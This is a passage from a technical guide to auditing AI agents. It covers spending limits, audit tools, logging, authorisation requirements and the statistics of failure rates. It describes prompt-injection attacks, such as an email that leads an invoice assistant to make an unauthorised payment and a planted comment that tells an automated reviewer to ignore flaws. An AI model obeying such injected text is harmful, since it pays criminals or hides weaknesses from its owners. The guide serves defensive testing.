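Chen and colleagues fitted separate estimates for each model and type of work, using records of ordinary runs. This is feasible for invoice processing, which follows much the same steps each week. It would be much harder for a general assistant, because nobody could list its subtasks in advance. The attacks also followed a fixed script, with no attempt to work around the budgets.

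### When a limit stops legitimate work

Zhang and colleagues' moderate settings allow five tool-using turns in a row. When they tested this limit on 60 legitimate workflows of eight to 12 steps, it interrupted every one at the sixth turn. A reviewer who tested it only on four-step tasks would have missed these interruptions.

They then changed the rule so that a long series of calls counted against the agent only if the retained conversation was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the cost limit still stopped seven of them. The full set of controls still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. They had designed the new rule using the same 60 workflows, so its results on them are not an independent test.

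The fixed $0.10 budget mentioned earlier, which stopped nine of 24 tasks, was part of a comparison between two ways of limiting cost. The agent completed 13 tasks under the fixed limit and 22 under a staged limit, which started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the host confirmed progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of staging, because the staged limit also allowed more spending. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have done just as well.

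The fixed limit of $0.10 was also below the median cost of a run under the staged limit, $0.114, so it was bound to stop many ordinary tasks. Caching probably mattered too, because eight of the nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had run before their staged counterparts, when much less of the input came from the cache. A limit based on the cost of cached test runs may stop the same work after a quiet period, when the cache has expired.

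### One budget for several agents

If $1 remains in a shared budget and five sub-agents check it at the same moment, each sees enough money for a $0.80 call, and together they can spend $4. When Khan reproduced this fault, the sub-agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with a lock, which makes each sub-agent wait until the previous one has reserved the money for its call.

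Khan also used the programming language Rust to make the mistake harder to introduce. Its compiler rejects code that copies a budget or reuses it after handing it to a sub-agent. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter enforced the limit just as well, so the extra protection matters mainly when an agent delegates work.

A budget also has to cover sub-agents created by other sub-agents. *Agent libOS* charges each agent's spending to that agent and to every agent above it in the chain. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) requires that the budgets an agent delegates stay within its own, and its delegation test found no violations. Muruaga's delegation budget, described earlier, also prevents an agent from getting a new allowance by creating another agent.

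OpenClaw limits sub-agents separately for each nested orchestrator. By default, an agent may have five active children. If the settings allow two levels, those five may have 25 active children between them. A separate limit on how many sub-agents run at once also applies to each orchestrator, not to the whole tree. The reviewer should therefore multiply the limits across levels to work out how many agents one request can start.

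### Limits from providers and frameworks

Owners don't have to build all of this themselves. The table below is based on Anthropic's *Session budgets*, OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Docker's *Budget*, and the documentation for AWS's AgentCore service and Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents.

| Limit | What it covers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
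| Anthropic session budget | One session, including its sub-agents | Each agent finishes its current request, then pauses |
| Anthropic Agent SDK | One query, including its sub-agents | The query stops when its estimated cost reaches the limit; separate settings cap nesting and simultaneous sub-agents |
| OpenAI hard limit | A month's use by a project or organisation | Requests fail, after a short delay |
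| Google Cloud spend cap | A month's use of one service in one project | New requests pause, and requests in progress finish |
| AWS AgentCore | One invocation of the agent | 75 steps and one hour by default, with no default token limit |
| Docker Agent | One run, including all its agents | The run stops at a limit on money, tokens or time; none applies by default |

Several of these limits permit more spending than their names suggest. Spending can exceed Anthropic's session budget by one request per agent. If 100 sub-agents are each partway through a $0.50 request when the session reaches its $20 budget, the final bill could approach $70.

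A session budget applies separately to each session a deployment starts. If every incoming email starts a session with a $20 limit, 1,000 emails could cost up to $20,000. The owner therefore also needs a limit on total use. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes session budgets as an addition to organisation-wide limits, not a replacement for them.

Monthly limits can be slow to take effect. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for project caps, and customers pay for what they use in the meantime. The financial agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour would have spent more than $8,000, on average, during a delay of that length. OpenAI's spend alerts don't stop spending, so the reviewer has to check that the owner has switched on the hard limit.

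Some limits can reset or switch off during use. Anthropic explains that in the Agent SDK, clearing the conversation restarts the budget, and a resumed session's earlier spending doesn't count towards the new limit. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap manually, it won't apply again that month unless they also raise the amount. The agent's credentials should never allow it to make such changes.

Limits also differ in what they count. AWS counts only output tokens towards AgentCore's token limit, so an agent that rereads a long conversation and writes short replies can run up a large bill without reaching the limit. Anthropic's session budget counts tokens, web searches and running time at list prices, but not the assistant's payments to suppliers, which need the separate checks described earlier.

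### Few safeguards in MCP projects

Zhang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of spending safeguard in public MCP projects. They read the full code of 95 randomly chosen servers and related components, and found at least one working safeguard in 17 of them (17.9%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 26.8%). Only one of the 95 limited cost, and none had all four kinds.

A quicker search of 3,830 projects had found safeguards in only 1.9%, but it usually covered one file per project. It missed 16 of the 17 that the full reading found, which is a good reason not to rely on a keyword search of a few files.

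The researchers could not see limits that owners set only at deployment. A server without a cost limit in its code isn't necessarily faulty, because it doesn't control the host's conversation. An owner who connects a public MCP server should therefore assume the host has to limit how much text the server returns and how often the agent calls it.

### Testing the limits

A reviewer can test a spending limit cheaply by setting it very low. Avilla gave a research agent a limit of $0.10, and it stopped at $0.12 after 11 tool calls. When Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the job for $1.83 in total.

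For the invoice assistant, the reviewer can use a test account and simulated payments to try the cases in which limits have failed:

- Make the supplier lookup return a very long but valid result, and record which control stops the run and what it has cost by then.
- Leave enough money for one request, then start five sub-agents together. If reservations work, the host should send only one request.
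- Crash the host after it sends a request but before it records the cost. After a restart, the balance should still allow for that request.
- Retry the task, resume it and clear the conversation. None of these should restore money that the task has already spent.
- Run the longest legitimate tasks with an empty cache, and count how many the limit interrupts.

The reviewer should compare the host's total with the provider's bill after each test. Anthropic's SDK, for example, estimates cost from a stored price list, so its figure can be wrong if prices have changed or the SDK doesn't recognise the model.

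## Turning code audits, live tests and logs into findings

The reviewer now has the agent's code and configuration, the results of her live tests, and the logs. Each supports a different kind of claim. If she bases a finding on the wrong kind of evidence, developers may fix something harmless or leave a real weakness in place.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Static analysis, which examines code and configuration without running the agent, is good at finding missing checks and excessive permissions. For the invoice assistant, the reviewer can see in the payment tool's code that nothing compares the payee with a list of suppliers. But she can't tell from the code whether a planted instruction would ever lead the model to pay someone who isn't on that list.

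Live testing can show that an outsider can reach a weakness, for example when a test email leads to a simulated payment. If no payment follows, the reviewer has learned only that this email failed. The test also has to examine the agent's actions as well as its replies, because an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool call, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

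Logs record what the agent did in ordinary use, including things no tester thought to try. They may reveal, for example, a payment to an unknown account last March, but they contain nothing about attacks nobody has attempted.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from a security laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, match kinds of evidence to four layers of an AI system:

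| Layer | Example of a weakness | Evidence needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone can use without logging in | Signature: a known pattern, such as a vulnerable version number | Fixed rules |
| Tools and protocols | An MCP server that runs outside text as a command | Semantic: an understanding of what the code or tool description does | A language model that reads the code |
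| Agent behaviour | An agent that a stranger can talk into misusing a tool | Behavioural: the result of a live interaction | Conversations with a simulated attacker |
| Model | A model that gives in to disguised harmful requests | Statistical: a rate over many attempts | Large sets of attacks |

They draw two rules from this. First, a method is valid only if it can produce the evidence the claim requires, so reading code cannot establish how often a model obeys planted instructions. Second, the reviewer should use the valid method that needs the fewest resources. When a version number answers the question, using a language model adds nothing and is slower and harder to reproduce.

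The layers overlap more than the table shows. One simulated payment is behavioural evidence and proves that an email can reach the payment tool, but estimating how often this happens takes many trials.

Even within one layer, findings can differ in strength. Tencent's scanner sometimes fetches an exposed file and confirms that it contains a password. In other cases it matches a version number against a list of known flaws, or reports a flaw only because it recognised the product. A finding should state which of these happened.

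### Agent Audit: searching the code

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, published in March, describe a free tool that scans an agent's Python code and configuration files. It looks for exposed passwords, overly broad MCP settings and programs that run with excessive privileges. It also traces data through each function:

1. It marks values that come from a user or a model.
2. It follows them through the function.
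3. It checks whether the code cleans or validates them on the way.
4. It reports a problem if they can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command.

The developers tested Agent Audit on 22 code samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, all from its rules for MCP settings. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 of the 42 with no false alarms. Bandit, another scanner, found 11 of the 37 the researchers scored it on. Much of Agent Audit's advantage came from MCP settings and exposed passwords, which the general scanners mostly don't check.

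Agent Audit's developers wrote both its rules and the benchmark, so it will probably perform worse on real projects. It also doesn't follow data from one function to another, and it checks languages other than Python only superficially. But it scans about 25,000 lines a second, so an owner can run it on every change.

### AgentLens: confirming that a weakness is reachable

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) combines code analysis with live tests. The tool builds a graph of the agent's parts and the calls and data that pass between them, then marks possible weaknesses and existing safeguards on it. It looks for paths from places where outside text can enter to operations that could do damage. For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns, and the tool runs the agent to see whether a security violation occurs. Security experts check the results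 by hand.

AgentLens produced 70 paths across five popular coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the 44 have received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities.

Lv and colleagues also compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and AgentFuzz, a tool that tests agents with single prompts. These are the numbers of confirmed vulnerabilities:

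| Agent tested | Agent Audit | AgentFuzz | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Aider | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Agent Audit scored zero on Langflow but 40 out of 42 on its own benchmark. One reason for the gap is that it reported problems that had no effect when the agent ran, such as dummy passwords in test files. Its developers designed it to flag risky code, so the comparison favours a tool that also runs the agent.

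To measure what AgentLens misses, the researchers gave it a version of OpenClaw with 20 known vulnerabilities. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. On its own, Claude Opus 4.6, the model AgentLens uses, found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, so the graph and the live tests seem to account for most of the result. The five coding agents have no independent list of vulnerabilities, so nobody knows how many AgentLens missed in them.

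A "confirmed" finding also doesn't always show that an outsider could exploit the flaw alone. AgentLens got Aider to request an internal address on a cloud server. A project file presented the address as documentation, but the simulated user also asked Aider to fetch it, and Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches anything. The test proved that Aider doesn't check where an address leads, but not that an outsider could trigger the request without the user's help. That difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix first.

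### The limits of automated reviewers

Language models that audit code tend to report too many findings. Yang and colleagues call this the main way such models fail as auditors, and they use much of the text in their detection rules to specify what the model should not report.

The choice of model also affects a scanner's accuracy. In a test of one scanner for malicious skill files with nine models, GPT-5.5 caught 99.0% of the risky skills but wrongly flagged 18.7% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. If 10 in every 1,000 skills were risky, the scanner would raise about 185 false alarms per 1,000 skills with GPT-5.5 and about 12 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The published rates are consistent with a test on 166 harmless skills, so small differences between models mean little.

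An automated reviewer is vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads code and tool results that an attacker may have written. A planted comment could contain an instruction to ignore a flaw or declare the audit finished. Tencent's tool instructs its model to treat everything it reads as untrusted, and separate code prevents the model from opening files outside the project. The second measure is more reliable because the first depends on the model following the instruction. Owners should check what an automated reviewer can access, as they would for any other agent.

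These tools also can't infer a company's rules from its code. A scanner can report that the finance sub-agent is able to make payments, but someone has to specify that a clerk's request for a summary does not authorise a payment.

### What the logs have to record

To trace a bad payment to a person, an investigator needs more than the tool's name and the time. Surapani and colleagues list what a log should contain, which for the invoice assistant would mean:

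- the clerk's original request;
- her identity, the scope she delegated and when it expires;
- the payment's arguments, with sensitive details hidden;
- the tool results that influenced later steps;
- the chain of agents at the moment of the call;
- the decision to allow or refuse the call, and the rule behind it;
- links showing where each important value came from, such as the account number.

The host should log refused calls as well, since a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack.

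Few organisations seem to have such records. In an industry survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. They treat such figures as only indicative because the organisations behind the surveys may have a commercial interest in the results.

Tracing is hardest when several agents work at once and each keeps its own log. The logs need a shared task identifier, and agents need to pass the original request along with the work. A reviewer can check this by picking a simulated payment and asking someone who didn't run the test to find out who requested the task.

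The agent must not be able to alter its own log. Each record can include a hash of the previous one, so that if a record is later changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next. Digital signatures can also prove which key was used to delegate a task, but not that the person who delegated it understood what would follow. Detailed logs also create a risk, because they collect bank details and private messages in one place.

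### Seven requirements and what still fails them

Surapani and colleagues also propose seven requirements for authorising an agent's actions. They rated how well ten families of existing mechanisms meet each one, then did the same for two products that companies can deploy today. The table shows the best rating any family received:

| Requirement | Best mechanism | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents |
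|---|---|---|---|
| Every call traces to a verified chain of principals | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |
| Delegation is explicit and bounded | Substantial | Substantial | Partial |
| Authority narrows at each handoff | Complete | None | None |
| The task limits what the agent can learn or disclose by combining tools | Partial | None | None |
| Authority expires or ends with the task | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
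| Independent code checks each call before it runs | Complete | Substantial | Substantial |
| Logs resist tampering and lead to a person | Substantial | Partial | Substantial |

"Complete" means only that a mechanism does everything it was designed to do. A sandbox, for example, is rated complete because it fully controls access to the machine, although it can't check whether a payment matches the clerk's request.

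In the third row, capability systems can already narrow authority at each handoff, but neither product uses them for this. In the fourth, which covers combinations of tools, no family earned more than a partial rating, so an owner can't solve the problem by choosing a better product. The researchers also rated an imagined workflow between agents of two organisations, and it met none of the seven requirements.

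The ratings are based on published papers and documentation, not inspections of working systems. Two of the researchers assigned them independently and at first disagreed on nine of the 70 mechanism ratings.

Surapani and colleagues turn the requirements into eight questions to answer before deployment. Each answer should come with evidence, such as a policy, a log extract or a test result:

1. Can the system's own records trace every consequential call to a named person?
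2. Can a reviewer read what authority a sub-agent has, and is it narrower than its parent's?
3. After the agent reads untrusted content, does a payment, message or change have to pass a stricter check than reading did?
4. Does cancelling a task stop calls that are waiting or in progress?
5. Does any authorisation depend on the model being truthful about its intentions?
6. Does each request for approval let a non-expert understand what authority they are lending?
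7. Can a user challenge an action afterwards, and do the records contain enough to settle the matter?
8. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task requires, and does anything limit that combination?

They expect most deployments to do badly on the fifth and eighth questions. The invoice assistant would fail the eighth, because it can read the inbox and send email. None of the eight questions covers spending, so the reviewer has to add the budget tests.

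### Writing a finding

Tencent's tool reports each finding with a title, a description of the evidence, a risk type, a severity and a suggested fix. For the disclosed flaws, Lv and colleagues add how the attack arrives, who supplies its text and which protection it breaks. These details help a developer judge whether an attack is realistic.

The example below applies the same ideas to the published case in which a request for a summary leads to an unauthorised payment. The test results are invented.

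| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Title | A request for a summary can lead to a payment |
| Severity | Critical |
| Affected authority | The company's payment key. The finance sub-agent can use it whatever the clerk asked for. |
| Precondition | An outsider emails the accounts inbox, and a clerk later asks for a summary. The attacker needs no login. |
| Observed behaviour | The reviewer inserted a payment call into a summary-only task five times, and the host ran it each time. In separate tests with 40 different emails, the assistant handed a payment to the sub-agent three times, and all three simulated payments went through. |
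| Worst outcome | The company pays a criminal any sum up to the balance of its account and can't recover the money. |
| Control outside the model | The host limits the sub-agent to actions that both the clerk's request and the sub-agent's role permit. It also refuses payments to unverified accounts. |
| Retest | Insert the same call by every route that can use the payment key. The host should refuse it each time. Then request a genuine payment, which should succeed. |

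The two tests in this finding support different claims. The inserted calls show that the host has no effective check, and five attempts are enough because the host's code behaves the same way each time. The emails show that an outsider can make the model propose the payment. If the report gave only the email result, the owner might try to fix the problem with a stricter prompt, which could make the model propose the payment less often but would leave the payment key just as exposed.

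The retest should include the genuine payment because a host that refused every payment would pass all the other checks. Before the assistant returns to normal work, the owner can also run it in shadow mode, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes. In this mode, the assistant works on real inputs, but the host blocks any action that would change the outside world. The records from these runs can serve as test cases for later versions.

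### Severity when the agent fails only sometimes

Three payments in 40 attempts is a rate of 7.5% (95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 19.9%), and the finding would still be critical at either end of that range. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of an injection depends on the authority the agent holds at the time, not on how clever the injected text is. By that standard, paying a thief is more serious than making mistakes in a summary, even if the payments are rare and the mistakes are frequent.

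The rate matters more when an owner wants to rely on the model's resistance. Suppose the owner leaves the host unchanged but switches to a stronger model. The reviewer sends 300 different emails, and the assistant proposes no unauthorised payments. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

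*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this rule to plan tests of agents that operate networks, and concludes that a claim of less than 1% needs a few hundred runs. The Wilson interval used earlier gives somewhat higher limits, such as 1.3% for 300 trials, because it is two-sided.

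A limit of 1% gives little assurance for a payment tool, because an attacker can keep sending emails. The reviewer could run 3,000 trials, but adding a check to the host would take less work and protect the money better.

The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. If the 300 trials were ten emails sent 30 times each, and the model always treated the same email the same way, the reviewer would have only ten independent results, and the upper limit would be 26%. Similarly, *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an adaptive attack with several attempts as one trial. It also warns that identical results don't mean there is no uncertainty.

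New test cases may be more informative than repeated runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 cases three times with one agent, and in 27 of its 30 categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. Some repetition is still worthwhile, since AgentLens found seven vulnerabilities in Aider on some runs and eight on others.

When a safeguard has to work every time, an average can look too good. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) reports a stricter measure, the estimated chance that *k* trials in a row all succeed. With *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate is

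C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. If the assistant behaves safely in nine of ten trials, its average is 90%, but the estimate for five in a row is 126/252, or 50%.

Crashed runs can also distort a result. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs. The paper calculates its results with such runs left out, counted as failed attacks and counted as successful attacks. If 12 of the reviewer's 300 runs had crashed, counting them as successful attacks would turn an attack success rate of zero into 4%. She should report the crashes separately, as *PACE* (2026) does, and check whether any happened after the assistant had proposed a payment.

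### When to review the agent again

A finding describes one version of the agent, so the report should record the model, settings, prompt, tools and permissions that the reviewer tested. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating a new prompt or policy like any other change to a live system, with a risk assessment beforehand and security monitoring afterwards. Other changes can undermine the old evidence too:

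| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or its settings | The measured rate of obeying planted instructions, and the cost of a run | Injection and budget tests |
| Tool or tool description | The map of what the agent can reach | The map, the code scan and tests of tool combinations |
| Prompt or policy | What the agent attempts, and what the host refuses | Live tests and inserted forbidden calls |
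| Permission, credential or sub-agent | The worst outcome | Checks on arguments, delegation and revocation |

Changing a model's settings can by itself greatly affect how well it resists injections. Claude Opus 5, for example, did much worse with its reasoning turned off.

Some changes happen without the owner's involvement. A provider may pass certain requests to another model, and an MCP server can rewrite its tool descriptions. Agent Audit can compare MCP settings with an earlier version and report differences. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change requires fresh authorisation. That remains a research idea. An agent's memory changes in ordinary use, so requiring an exact match would constantly interrupt work. An owner could start with the parts that should stay fixed, and have the host refuse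 payments when the prompt or list of tools differs from the version the reviewer tested.
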